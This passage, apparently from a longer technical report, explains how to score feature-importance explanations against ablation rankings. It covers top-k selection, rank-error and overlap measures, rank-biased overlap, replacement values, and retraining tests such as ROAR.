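Researchers can take the top k features from the ablation ranking, from the explanation, or from both and combine them. Two more explanations, V and W, show how much this choice matters. V moves the least important feature to first place, and W moves the most important one to last place. Each leaves the other nine in the right relative order. The table gives the summed rank errors for k = 3.

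| Explanation | Order | True top 3 | Explanation's top 3 | Both combined | True top 3, ranks recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 1 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Y | 5 1 2 3 4 0 6 7 8 9 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| V | 9 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| W | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 0 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

V wins over the true top 3, W over the explanation's own top 3, and Y when the two groups are combined.

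When the top features are chosen by the ablation ranking, the score mostly misses false alarms. V ranks a useless feature first, but that feature's error of nine places isn't counted. V also pushes each important feature down one place, and only those errors count. When the top features are chosen by the explanation instead, the score misses omissions. W leaves out the most important feature, but that error isn't counted, and W's own top three features are each only one place off.

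Such omissions are common in practice. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the reasons that language models give for their own outputs. In an exploratory test, GPT-5.4 ranked every feature behind its recommendations of an advisor, and the researchers then altered each feature in turn. On average, the top three features were more necessary to the output than those ranked fourth to sixth. But in 55% of the responses, at least one feature ranked below third was more necessary than the least necessary of the top three, and a test of only the top three would have missed it.

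Combining the two groups catches both kinds of mistake, so it is the best default for comparing explanations. The combined group can contain from k to 2k features, so the mean error is easier to compare than the sum.

Scoring only the top features also makes the errors lopsided. Feature 0 can only move down, and feature 2 can rise at most two places but fall seven. Suppose an explanation's scores are the true effects plus random noise that is equally likely to raise or lower them. The true top features will then, on average, appear too low in the explanation. If researchers instead select the top features by the explanation's scores, the same noise makes those features look overrated. A developer therefore can't tell from the direction of these errors whether a method underrates important features.

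### Recomputed ranks and percentages

The last column of the table gives the scores when the code discards the other seven features before ranking. X then scores perfectly because features 0, 1 and 2 are in the right order among themselves, even though feature 2 is last in the full list. V also scores perfectly, even though the feature it ranks first is useless. Recomputed ranks measure only the order within the chosen group. Keeping the ranks from the full list is better for checking whether important features are near the top.

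Some papers define k as a number of features, others as a percentage, and a few use both. *Robust Ranking Explanations* compares the top 50 features for images of digits, but removes between 1% and 50% of the features in a separate test. The two definitions differ most when inputs vary in length. The top 10% is 2 words in a 20-word review and 20 words in a 200-word review. A fixed number suits a test of what people will read, since people generally don't read ten times as many reasons when a review is ten times as long. A percentage keeps the test's difficulty more even across inputs, but it depends on how researchers divide the input into features, as with Schwab and Karlen's blocks and pixels.

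### Why correlations shrink near the top

Many studies correlate scores with effects instead of computing rank errors. Keeping only the top features can lower this correlation even if the explanation is equally accurate for all features. The remaining features have similar effects, so the differences between them are small, but the noise in their scores is as large as before. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

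Suppose that scores rise with effects along a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere, and that the correlation over all features is r. If the standard deviation of the effects among the selected features is u times the standard deviation among all of them, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If effects are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 over all features falls to 0.63 over the top half, 0.48 over the top tenth and 0.41 over the top 2.5%. Someone comparing a method scored on all features with one scored on only the top 2.5% might conclude that the second was much worse, although the two could be equally good.

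Real effects often aren't normally distributed. If a few are large and the rest are close to zero, the effects of the top features can be further apart than the others, and scoring only those features may raise the correlation. Xie and Al-Moubayed warned that selecting features by SHAP score would lower SHAP's correlation with the effects. For their linear probe, however, the correlation was higher in the top 20 features (0.356) than in all 116 (0.241), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

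Scoring only a few features also makes the correlation less precise. For a correlation of 0.8 across five features, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.99. With 20 features, the interval is 0.55 to 0.92.

### Overlap and agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned what the data scientists told them into measures that need no correlation. They designed these to compare two explanations, but the ablation ranking can take the place of one. Let $T_k$ be the true top k features and $E_k$ the explanation's top k, and let $t_i$ and $e_i$ be feature i's ranks in the two lists. Then

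$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k \cap E_k|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_k \cap E_k : t_i = e_i\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign in both lists, again divided by k. Signed rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank. One data scientist used a loan refusal to explain why signs matter. If two explanations both list bankruptcy, but one has it counting against the refusal, only the other makes the decision look trustworthy. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which makes agreement between explanations a goal of training, uses the same four measures.

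Krishna and colleagues select the top features by absolute score, so the ablation ranking should use absolute effects here as well.

Feature agreement avoids the question of whose top features to use, because both sets have k members and each feature wrongly included means one wrongly left out. But it ignores order, so all four explanations in the table score 0.67 for sharing two of the true top three features. Rank agreement separates X and Y (0.67) from V and W (0), but it gives no credit for a feature that is close to its true rank. V ranks features 0 and 1 one place too low, so they add nothing to its score.

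Both measures should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. With p features, two random lists have an average feature agreement of k/p and an average rank agreement of 1/p. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, one of their datasets, which describes criminal defendants by seven features. Two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two lists could score below 0.6, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. They report that feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, as one would expect even from random lists.

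Their results for news articles are easier to interpret. They used the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text, so two random lists would share roughly 25% of their words. Two gradient methods had a feature agreement well above that, at 0.61. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but the chance level for a text of average length is only about 0.02.

Chance levels also help to explain what happens when k varies. Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement on COMPAS fell as k grew. Its chance level doesn't depend on k, so the fall means that the methods placed the same feature at the same rank more often near the top than further down. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports the opposite trend for agreement on which words matter, which generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence. It has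 to reach 1 in the end, since two lists that include every word must match. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling removes most of this effect:

$$\frac{\text{feature agreement} - k/p}{1 - k/p}$$

A feature agreement of 0.67 for three features out of ten becomes 0.52.

### Distances between short lists

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, wanted to compare search engines, which show a user only the first page of results. They point out that plain overlap treats two top-10 lists as nearly identical even if one is the reverse of the other. One of their solutions adapts the footrule by putting every missing item just below the end of the list. With ranks that start at 0, this is the same as capping all ranks at k:

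$$F_k = \sum_i \left|\min(t_i, k) - \min(e_i, k)\right|$$

The distance is 0 for identical lists and k(k + 1) for lists with nothing in common. For k = 3 the maximum is 12, and X scores 2, while Y, V and W each score 6. X does well because its only mistake in the top three is replacing the third feature. X's full ranking puts feature 2 last, but someone who reads only three features would also miss it in fourth place.

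Fagin and colleagues also adapt the count of wrongly ordered pairs. A feature on the list counts as ranked above one that isn't, which determines the order of most pairs. If two features are both on one list and both missing from the other, they count as tied in the second, and the pair adds a penalty, as in the distances for partial rankings. By this count, X has one wrong pair, V and W have three each, and Y has five. The capped footrule gives Y, V and W the same score, but Y is worst by the pair count because its false alarm is in first place and the true first feature is missing.

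Both distances can be computed from the two lists alone, so they are suitable for LIME, which gives most features no score.

### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap replaces the fixed cutoff with weights that decline gradually. Webber and colleagues introduced it in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (2010), basing it on a simple model of a reader. The reader looks at the first item and then goes on to each next one with a fixed probability θ, called the persistence. If $A_d$ is the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common,

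$$\text{RBO} = (1-\theta)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}\theta^{d-1}A_d$$

The weight of each depth d is the probability that the reader stops there, so the result is the overlap the reader can expect to see. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The reader looks at 3.3 items on average when persistence is 0.7, and 10 when it is 0.9.

With a persistence of 0.7, X scores 0.80, Y scores 0.51, and V and W both score 0.49 (counting the overlap as complete beyond the tenth feature). The user still has to choose the persistence, and that choice can change the winner. X is barely ahead of Y at 0.9 (0.82 against 0.80) and slightly behind at 0.95. But the scores shift gradually as the persistence changes, whereas adding a single feature changed the winner under the summed rank errors.

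Rank-biased overlap also works when only the beginning of each list is known. That part sets lower and upper bounds on the overlap between the full lists, and the bounds can only tighten as more of each list is revealed.

*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that breaking ties by document number in both lists inflates this measure too. The paper's version for comparisons with a reference ranking, which is the one to use with ablation, gives the average over all ways of breaking the ties without trying each one.

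### Choosing k for each input

A fixed k can cover most of one explanation and much less of another. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of demographic bias in language models, selected the 100 highest-scoring internal features in each layer. These features accounted for 75% to 85% of the total absolute score in most layers, but only about 30% in the first.

One remedy is to fix the share of the total effect and let k vary. With a threshold of 80%, k would be the smallest number of features whose absolute ablation effects add up to at least 80% of the total. The four blocks of the digit 8 have absolute effects of 1.56, 0.75, 0.53 and 0.19. The top two account for 76% and the top three for 94%, so k would be 3.

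For text, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) sets k to the number of words that score higher than both their neighbors and the sentence average. Suppose the words of "the food was superb and the service quick" have scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.03, 0.45, 0.05, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.30. The average is 0.14. "Superb" and "quick" meet both conditions, so k is 2. "Food" scores higher than its neighbors but below the average, and "service" is above the average but next to a higher score. Treating neighboring words as one signal prevents a long phrase from filling the whole list. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation* found that choosing k from the scores in a similar way made methods agree more, particularly two gradient methods.

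Conti and colleagues choose k by how far down the order is repeatable. They run a method many times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure how far apart two distributions p and q are:

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.81. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least a chosen distance apart. In a comparison on random forests, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's for every input in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of the inputs in the other two. Like other measures of stability, k-stability doesn't test whether the order matches ablation.

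Researchers who compare several methods with ablation should choose k, the number of top features to score, from the ablation effects. Otherwise each method has its own cutoff, and a method that picks out one feature gets an easier test than one that picks out ten.

### Estimating the top of the ranking directly

Most methods score every feature and then discard all but the top k. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, argue that this wastes data and computation on the discarded features. Their method, RAMPART, trains many small models, each on a random sample of the data and of the features. It ranks the features within each model, averages each feature's ranks, and keeps the better half. It then repeats this with the remaining features, so the features that are hardest to tell apart get the most computation. All eliminated features receive rank k, as in the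 capped footrule.

Chen, Tang and Allen prove that, with enough small models, RAMPART has a high probability of ranking the top k features correctly. The proof assumes that no features tie within the top k and that the small models order any two features correctly more often than not. Strong correlations between features could break the second assumption, and Chen, Tang and Allen say that correlated features remain a difficulty.

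In simulated data with 500 features, of which ten mattered, RAMPART recovered the true order better than SHAP, shuffling features, and the standard importance scores for each type of model, as measured by rank-biased overlap with a persistence of 0.7. Its advantage was largest when the true importances were well separated. RAMPART also ranked 1,104 genes by their influence on how 259 cancer cell lines responded to a drug. Earlier research had linked all ten top genes to related cancers or to the biological pathways involved, though that is weaker evidence than a match with a known true order.

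RAMPART trains new models to rank features by their general importance in a dataset, so it can't explain one prediction of an existing model. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that can. It trains a ranking for a fixed model by measuring how the output changes when the top k features are added or removed together, for many values of k, so there is no need to choose a single cutoff. Because the method removes features in groups, its best order can differ from the ablation ranking, as it could for the hotel review with two interchangeable words.

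## How does the way a feature is removed change the ranking?

Rank error compares an explanation with an ablation ranking, but one model and one input can have several such rankings, depending on what a researcher puts in place of the removed feature. This is true even of a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$, replacing that value with $b_i$ leaves the rest of the sum alone, so

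$$\text{effect}_i = w_i(x_i - b_i)$$

Suppose features A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Replacing each value with zero gives effects of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, so A ranks first. If the features' means in the data are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, replacing each value with its mean gives effects of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the order reverses. A has the largest weight, but its value here equals its mean, so replacing it with the mean changes nothing.

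An explanation that multiplies each weight by its input has a mean rank error of 0 if the researcher replaces removed features with zeros. The error rises to 1.33, the worst possible for three features, if the researcher replaces them with their means instead.

In general, feature $i$ ranks above feature $k$ when

$$w_i x_i - w_k x_k > w_i b_i - w_k b_k$$

For A and C, the left side is 0.3. The right side is 0 when zeros replace the removed features and 1.1 when means do, so A and C swap ranks between the two methods. Features with similar values of $w_i x_i$ are the easiest to reorder, and a large image has many of them.

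One of Schwab and Karlen's referees objected to zero and the mean as replacement values, and the linear model supports the objection. Each is a particular alternative to the actual value, not an absence of information, so the effect is a comparison with that alternative. Zero can also be ambiguous, because many developers subtract each feature's mean before training, which makes zero the mean. A paper that reports zero replacement should therefore state whether the replacement came before or after this step.

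### What each replacement measures

The table shows five replacements for the same model and input. The fourth row assumes that the expected value of each feature, given the other two, is 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C.

| Replacement | Average effects of A, B, C | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | A B C |
| The feature's mean, or random draws from its own distribution | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | C B A |
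| Uniform noise between 0 and 1 | −0.3, 0, 0.4 | C B A |
| Random draws that fit the other two features | 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 | B A C |
| A value 0.01 lower | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | A B C |

Replacing a feature with zero works when the feature can sensibly be absent, such as ink in an image of a digit, although all the blank pixels tie because they are already zero. In a loan table, zero is a real and very bad income, so the effect shows how the model would treat an applicant with no income. Using the mean avoids this extreme, but any feature already close to its mean then has a small effect, and a category such as marital status has no mean. For tables, *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) uses the median of a numerical column and the most common value of a categorical one.

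Random draws compare the prediction with the model's output over a typical range of values. In *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, Merrick replaces a column's value with values from other rows and averages the increase in the model's error. In a linear model, random draws and the mean have the same average effect on the prediction, but this may not be true of other models. If an alarm sounds only above 30 degrees and the mean temperature is 20, replacing a reading of 35 with the mean always silences the alarm, while random draws would still sometimes set it off.

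Drawing at random also adds sampling error to the ablation ranking. Merrick gives a 95% confidence interval for each feature's importance, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. His measure covers a whole dataset, but the same calculation works for one input and many draws.

Replacing a feature's value with a random draw that ignores the other features can produce an impossible input, such as a yearly income of $36,000 next to a monthly income of $9,000. Draws conditional on the other features avoid this, but they measure what a feature adds to what the other features already imply. Monthly income determines yearly income, so the only possible draw for yearly income is its actual value, and the measured effect is zero however heavily the model relies on it.

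Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, does much the same for images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) objects to it with the example of a classifier that recognizes a canine by the snow behind it. The generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings, so removing the background hardly changes the output, even though the classifier depends on it. This result correctly measures what one patch of snow adds to the rest, but it is badly misleading about what the classifier uses.

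Blurring removes detail but leaves the approximate color, so it understates the importance of any region that matters for its color. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, point out that a slight blur removes little information, while a heavy one approaches a patch of plain color. They required accuracy to fall to zero on fully blurred images, and chose a radius of 14 pixels on that basis.

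With text, a researcher can delete a word, as Schwab and Karlen did with Twitter messages, but deletion moves every later word forward and can change the meaning of what remains. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", so the measured effect includes the model's response to a positive review as well as the loss of a word. Replacing the word with a blank marker keeps the other words in position, but a model that never saw the marker in training may respond to it unpredictably.

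The last row of the table is a small example of an adversarial change, which shifts each feature slightly in the direction that hurts the prediction most. Such a change removes almost no information. In a linear model, a shift of size ε changes the output by ε|w_i|, so the ranking depends only on the weights, not on the input's values. Like a gradient, an adversarial change measures how sensitive the model is to a feature.

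### How large a piece to remove

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can be removed piece by piece as 50,176 single pixels, 12,544 blocks of 2 by 2, or 196 blocks of 16 by 16, and this choice can change the ranking. If block A contains pixels with effects of 1.0, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, and block B contains four pixels with effects of 0.3, the highest-ranked pixel is in block A. But in a linear model, a block's effect is the sum of its pixels' effects, so block B ranks above block A, with 1.2 against 0.4. If a researcher scored each block by its highest pixel instead of the sum, an explanation that was correct for every pixel could still look wrong for the blocks.

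In a neural network, the effect of removing a block of pixels needn't equal the sum of the effects of removing each pixel alone. Neighboring pixels often carry the same information, so removing one may do nothing, while removing a block of 256 can hide an eye or a wheel. A larger block therefore gives a clearer effect, but it can't show which part of the block mattered, and it puts a larger artificial shape into the image. Some networks have a natural unit to remove. A vision transformer, for example, first cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, so removing a whole patch at least matches how the model divides its input.

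Tables have a similar problem. Before training a neural network, developers usually give each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. In Adult, a census dataset that Hameed and colleagues used, 8 categorical columns become 100. Setting a married person's "married" column to 0 leaves them with no marital status. Hameed and colleagues instead treat marital status as one feature, add up its columns' importance scores, and replace its value with another valid category. They found that this made the results less noisy.

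The choice of unit also changes the chance level, from about 65 places for 196 blocks to about 16,700 for 50,176 pixels.

### Missing information or a strange input?

When removing a feature changes a model's output, the cause may be the lost information or the strangeness of the altered input. Machine-learning models are reliable only on data like their training data, and photographs with black squares differ from ordinary photographs. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

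Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, where it classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

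Rank error involves a much milder change, since it ablates one feature at a time. Replacing one of 196 blocks alters about half a percent of the image. The disturbance from a replacement can change the ranking only if it differs between blocks, because an equal disturbance would add the same amount to every effect. A black square on a bright sky creates four sharp edges, while the same square on a dark doorway is almost invisible, so black replacement could push blocks of sky up the ranking even if the model ignores the sky. Because losing one block's information also has a small effect, even a modest disturbance can reorder blocks.

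Brocki and Chung tried to separate the two causes without retraining. They blurred the pixels that an explanation ranked highest and measured the loss of accuracy. To estimate how much of the loss came from the blurring itself, they repeated the test with explanations from other, randomly chosen images, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. These explanations have similar shapes but contain no information about which pixels matter in the image being tested. For ResNet-50, the estimated loss from blurring itself was small enough that four explanation methods could still be ranked meaningfully. The estimate assumes that blurring a given shape does the same damage in every image, which is reasonable for an average over many images but not for ranking the blocks of a single image.

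A better replacement value would reduce the disturbance, but Picard and colleagues found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image similar to the training data. They tested 11 replacements on ResNet-50, including zero, the mean and median colors, two kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. They measured information removal by how far the model's raw class scores fell, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. None of the 11 did well on both measures. The model also confidently assigned a class to most images made up entirely of the replacement, so a patch that looks empty to people can still influence the network's prediction.

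Their own proposal is an image computed separately for each network so that the last layer receives only zeros. It balanced removal and strangeness better than the standard replacements. The whole image is neutral for the network, but rank error would insert only a patch of it into a photograph, where the patch is not guaranteed to be neutral.

### Retraining and its critics

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of explanation methods. For every training and test image, they replaced the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that a method ranked highest. They then trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. A method did well if these networks' accuracy fell sharply. The full study covered 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections.

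Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method were no better than a random ranking, and often worse. The same was true of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Only two variants clearly beat a random ranking, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that uses their variance.

A retrained network is a different model, however, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. If accuracy holds up, the explanation of the original may still have been right, because the new network may have found information that the original never used. For the same reason, retraining can't supply the reference ranking for rank error, and it would also require a new network for every pixel.

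Retraining can also penalize a good explanation because the shape of the removed area can give away the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022). Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network learns to use the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation seems to have failed. To prevent this, they fill the hole with a noisy estimate of the missing pixels, which makes its outline hard to detect. They found that, with this replacement, skipping the retraining made no significant difference to the results and cut the computation time from 100 minutes to 43 seconds.

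Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identified a problem with negative scores. Suppose a striped patch appears in 30 photographs of cats and 70 of tigers. The patch is evidence for "tiger", so a correct explanation gives it a positive score in the tiger photographs and a negative one in the cat photographs. ROAR removes the highest scores first, which deletes the patch from the tigers and leaves it on the cats. The patch, which meant a 30% chance of a cat before the removal, now always means a cat, and the new network learns this. This is consistent with Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores of the basic methods, which removes the signs, made those methods slightly better than random.

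Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, then retraining only the network's last layer. This keeps most of the original model and takes about a hundredth of the computation. They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image datasets, with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and integrated gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients came first on all three.

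They take this as a sign that the new test is sound, because theory led them to expect integrated gradients to win. But picking the expected winner is only weak evidence that a test is sound. Their larger-scale results are more informative. On Swin, a vision transformer, integrated gradients did hardly better than random, which they did not expect.

ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels by its method's ranking lowered a retrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to about 30%, the sharpest drop among the methods compared. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for distribution shift, but note that the computation it requires has confined it to small studies. ROAR is a defensible test of which pixels are informative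 about the class, but it has the problems that Rong, Cai and their colleagues describe when it is used to test what one trained model does.

### Do the rankings of methods change too?

The linear example concerns the ranking of features within one input. Most experiments on replacement values concern the ranking of explanation methods, and they usually remove many pixels together. In the deletion test, a researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels first and averages the model's output along the way, so a lower average is better. In the insertion test, the researcher starts with a fully altered image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher average is better.

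Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing only what replaced the removed features. The order of the methods varied so much that a researcher could favor a particular method by choosing the replacement. The insertion test gave a steadier order, but this was because about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, so it mostly rewarded methods for quickly getting the model back to familiar input. Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't stabilize the order.

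Picard and colleagues also prove that, for a linear model with zero replacement, ranking features by $w_i x_i$ gives the best possible deletion score. Several methods produce this order, including integrated gradients from a black image and removing one feature at a time. If removal instead means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, they conclude that the best order is by the weights $w_i$, which plain gradients give.

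The conclusion about noise needs a correction. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and the deletion score is lowest when the features with the lowest weights come first. The conclusion holds for positive weights if features are ranked by the size of the change instead of its direction. The main point still holds under either ranking, since the best order no longer depends on the input's values. But the experiments replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. In a linear model, replacing a feature has an average effect of $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, which may give a different order.

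Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared 14 explanation methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. They used deletion with black pixels, insertion from a black image, insertion from a blurred image, and a test of their own based on adversarial changes. Their test shifts every pixel by one brightness level out of 255 in the harmful direction, then undoes the shifts in the order the explanation gives. The table shows how four of the methods rank among the 14 by average score. GradCAM and ReciproCAM take their scores from one of the network's later layers.

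| Method | Deletion, black | Insertion, black | Insertion, blurred | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 5 (tied) | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| GradCAM | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| ReciproCAM | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, can be calculated from the average scores of all 14 methods. It is 0.68 between the two insertion tests, which differ only in whether the replacement is black or blurred. It is 0.13 between blurred insertion and the adversarial test, and −0.34 between deletion and insertion with black, so changing the direction of the test changed the ranking more than changing black to blur.

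Nieradzik and colleagues included two controls that should rank last, a random map and a simple edge detector. Across 15 combinations of dataset and network, the random map came last in all 15 under the adversarial test, 12 under blurred insertion, 11 under black insertion and only 2 under deletion. Under deletion, it ranked above GradCAM on average, which is good evidence against deletion with black pixels. Their own adversarial test also ranked the methods most consistently across the combinations, with an average tau of 0.466, against 0.236 for deletion. These figures measure stability across datasets and networks, not agreement between removal rules.

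The adversarial test is consistent and passes the controls, but it isn't neutral. Its changes follow the gradient, and for small changes each pixel's effect is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient, as in the linear model. So it isn't surprising that SmoothGrad and plain gradients come first and second.

In a smaller experiment, by contrast, the ranking stays the same. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* tests three methods on one network, replacing removed features with noise, zeros or blur, and scores each method by insertion minus deletion. The new method, Ra-NEM, always ranks first, followed by RISE (which hides random parts of the image and averages the outputs) and integrated gradients. But Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur, and its training used the same three replacements. A ranking of three methods with wide gaps is also much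 less likely to change than a ranking of 14.

SmoothGrad did worse than random under ROAR, but it came first of four methods in Brocki and Chung's test with blur and first of 14 under adversarial changes. These results give a strong reason to expect that a method that does well under one removal rule may do badly under another. None of these studies measured rank error, so they don't show how much rankings based on rank error would change with the removal rule.

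### Using several replacement values

The simplest precaution is to compute the ablation ranking with two or three replacements and report how closely the rankings agree. For 196 blocks, three fixed replacements take 589 runs of the model, compared with 197 for one.

The agreement also limits how well any explanation can do. Getting from one ablation ranking to another by way of the explanation can't be shorter than going directly, because the footrule obeys the triangle inequality:

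$$D(E, R_1) + D(E, R_2) \ge D(R_1, R_2)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation's order, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two ablation rankings. If the rankings from black and blurred patches differ by 20 places per block on average, any explanation's error, averaged over the two rankings, must be at least 10 places per block. An average error of 12 places would then be close to the best possible, even though it looks large on its own.

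A researcher can also list each block's best and worst rank across the replacements. A block that always ranks between 0 and 5 is important under every replacement tried, and an explanation that ranks it 90th is clearly wrong. If a block's rank varies from 3 to 120, these ranks can't show whether an explanation placed it correctly. Averaging the effects over all the replacements would hide this difference and mix answers to separate questions.

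Some extreme replacement values are bad enough to leave out, because they can make an explanation look excellent simply by breaking the model quickly. Hameed and colleagues trained a model on shuffled labels and treated its performance as a floor, since a model that has lost information shouldn't do worse than one that never had any. Across 1,350 experiments on five datasets, they compared replacing features with the median, random draws and the most distant possible value. They measured how far performance fell below the floor, and for how long, while the features being tested still seemed to matter. For explanations of single predictions, this measure was 0.007 for the median, 0.008 for random draws and 0.024 for the most distant value.

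### Is it fair to match the removal to the explanation?

Many explanations already compare the input with a reference. Integrated gradients measures the change from a chosen reference image, often black, and SHAP uses a sample of background data. Cai and colleagues argue that the test should use the same reference as the explanation, because the scores have no clear meaning without it. The linear example supports this, since integrated gradients gives each feature a score of $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which is correct for whichever reference the user chooses. Testing scores computed from zero against effects computed from the means would give the worst possible rank error, even though the scores are correct for their own reference. ROAR had a similar mismatch, because Hooker and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a black image but replaced pixels with the mean color.

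The objection to matching the test's replacement values to the explanation's reference is that the test can become circular. Integrated gradients can't fail a matched test on a linear model, and a method that scores features by removing them one at a time can't fail it on any model, because its scores are the ablation effects. Hameed and colleagues varied the reference and the replacement separately so that a match between them wouldn't distort the comparison.

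For neural networks, a matched test can still expose errors, as the poor result on Swin shows. Cai and colleagues give a small example in which integrated gradients ranks inputs incorrectly. If the output is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and both inputs are 1, the method gives each a score of 0 relative to a reference of (0, 0), because the inputs rise together along the path and the output never changes. But setting either input to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. If a third input contributes 0.5, integrated gradients ranks it first, even though removing it has the smallest effect of the three.

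So matching is fair for checking whether a method makes the comparison it is meant to make. It can't show which of two methods with different references is better, because each would be tested differently. To compare them, the researcher has to choose a replacement that suits the purpose of the explanation and then set every method to the same reference where possible. For example, a rejected loan applicant probably wants to know how the application differed from successful ones, so the lender can draw the replacement values from approved applicants and use those same applicants as SHAP's background sample.

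Hameed and colleagues tested a reference of this type, drawn from training examples of the class opposite to the prediction. They scored explanations by how much faster the model's performance fell than under a random order. For single predictions, averaged over their three replacement rules, the opposite-class reference scored 0.229, a general training sample 0.195, the median 0.081 and the five most similar examples 0.037. The median did poorly even though it was also one of the replacement rules, but these averages don't show how it did when the median was also used as the replacement.

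## How do explanations fare against ablation, and do other tests agree?

Researchers have compared importance scores with measured ablation effects since at least 2019, but they have almost always used a correlation. None of the studies below reports a rank error for each feature, and only one, on database columns, uses the footrule.

### Attention weights in text classifiers

The attention weights that a text model gives to the words of an input add up to 1, so they can be read as importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation on recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions. They deleted one word at a time, measured how much the output probabilities changed, up or down, and computed Kendall's tau between the weights and these effects for each text. The table gives some of their results. Where a cell has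 two figures, they are for the two classes.

| Texts | Average length in words | Mean tau | Texts with a significant tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from movie reviews | 19 | 0.34, 0.33 | 47%, 47% |
| Whole movie reviews | 179 | 0.30, 0.31 | 99%, 98% |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.05, 0.14 | 28%, 51% |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 1,858 | 0.44, 0.38 | 100%, 100% |
| News articles with a name to fill in | 761 | 0.16 | 95% |

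The last column mostly reflects text length, because even a weak correlation becomes significant with enough words. Under the noise model used earlier to convert tau into places, a tau of 0.30 in a 179-word review corresponds to a mean rank error of about 43 places, compared with 60 for a random order.

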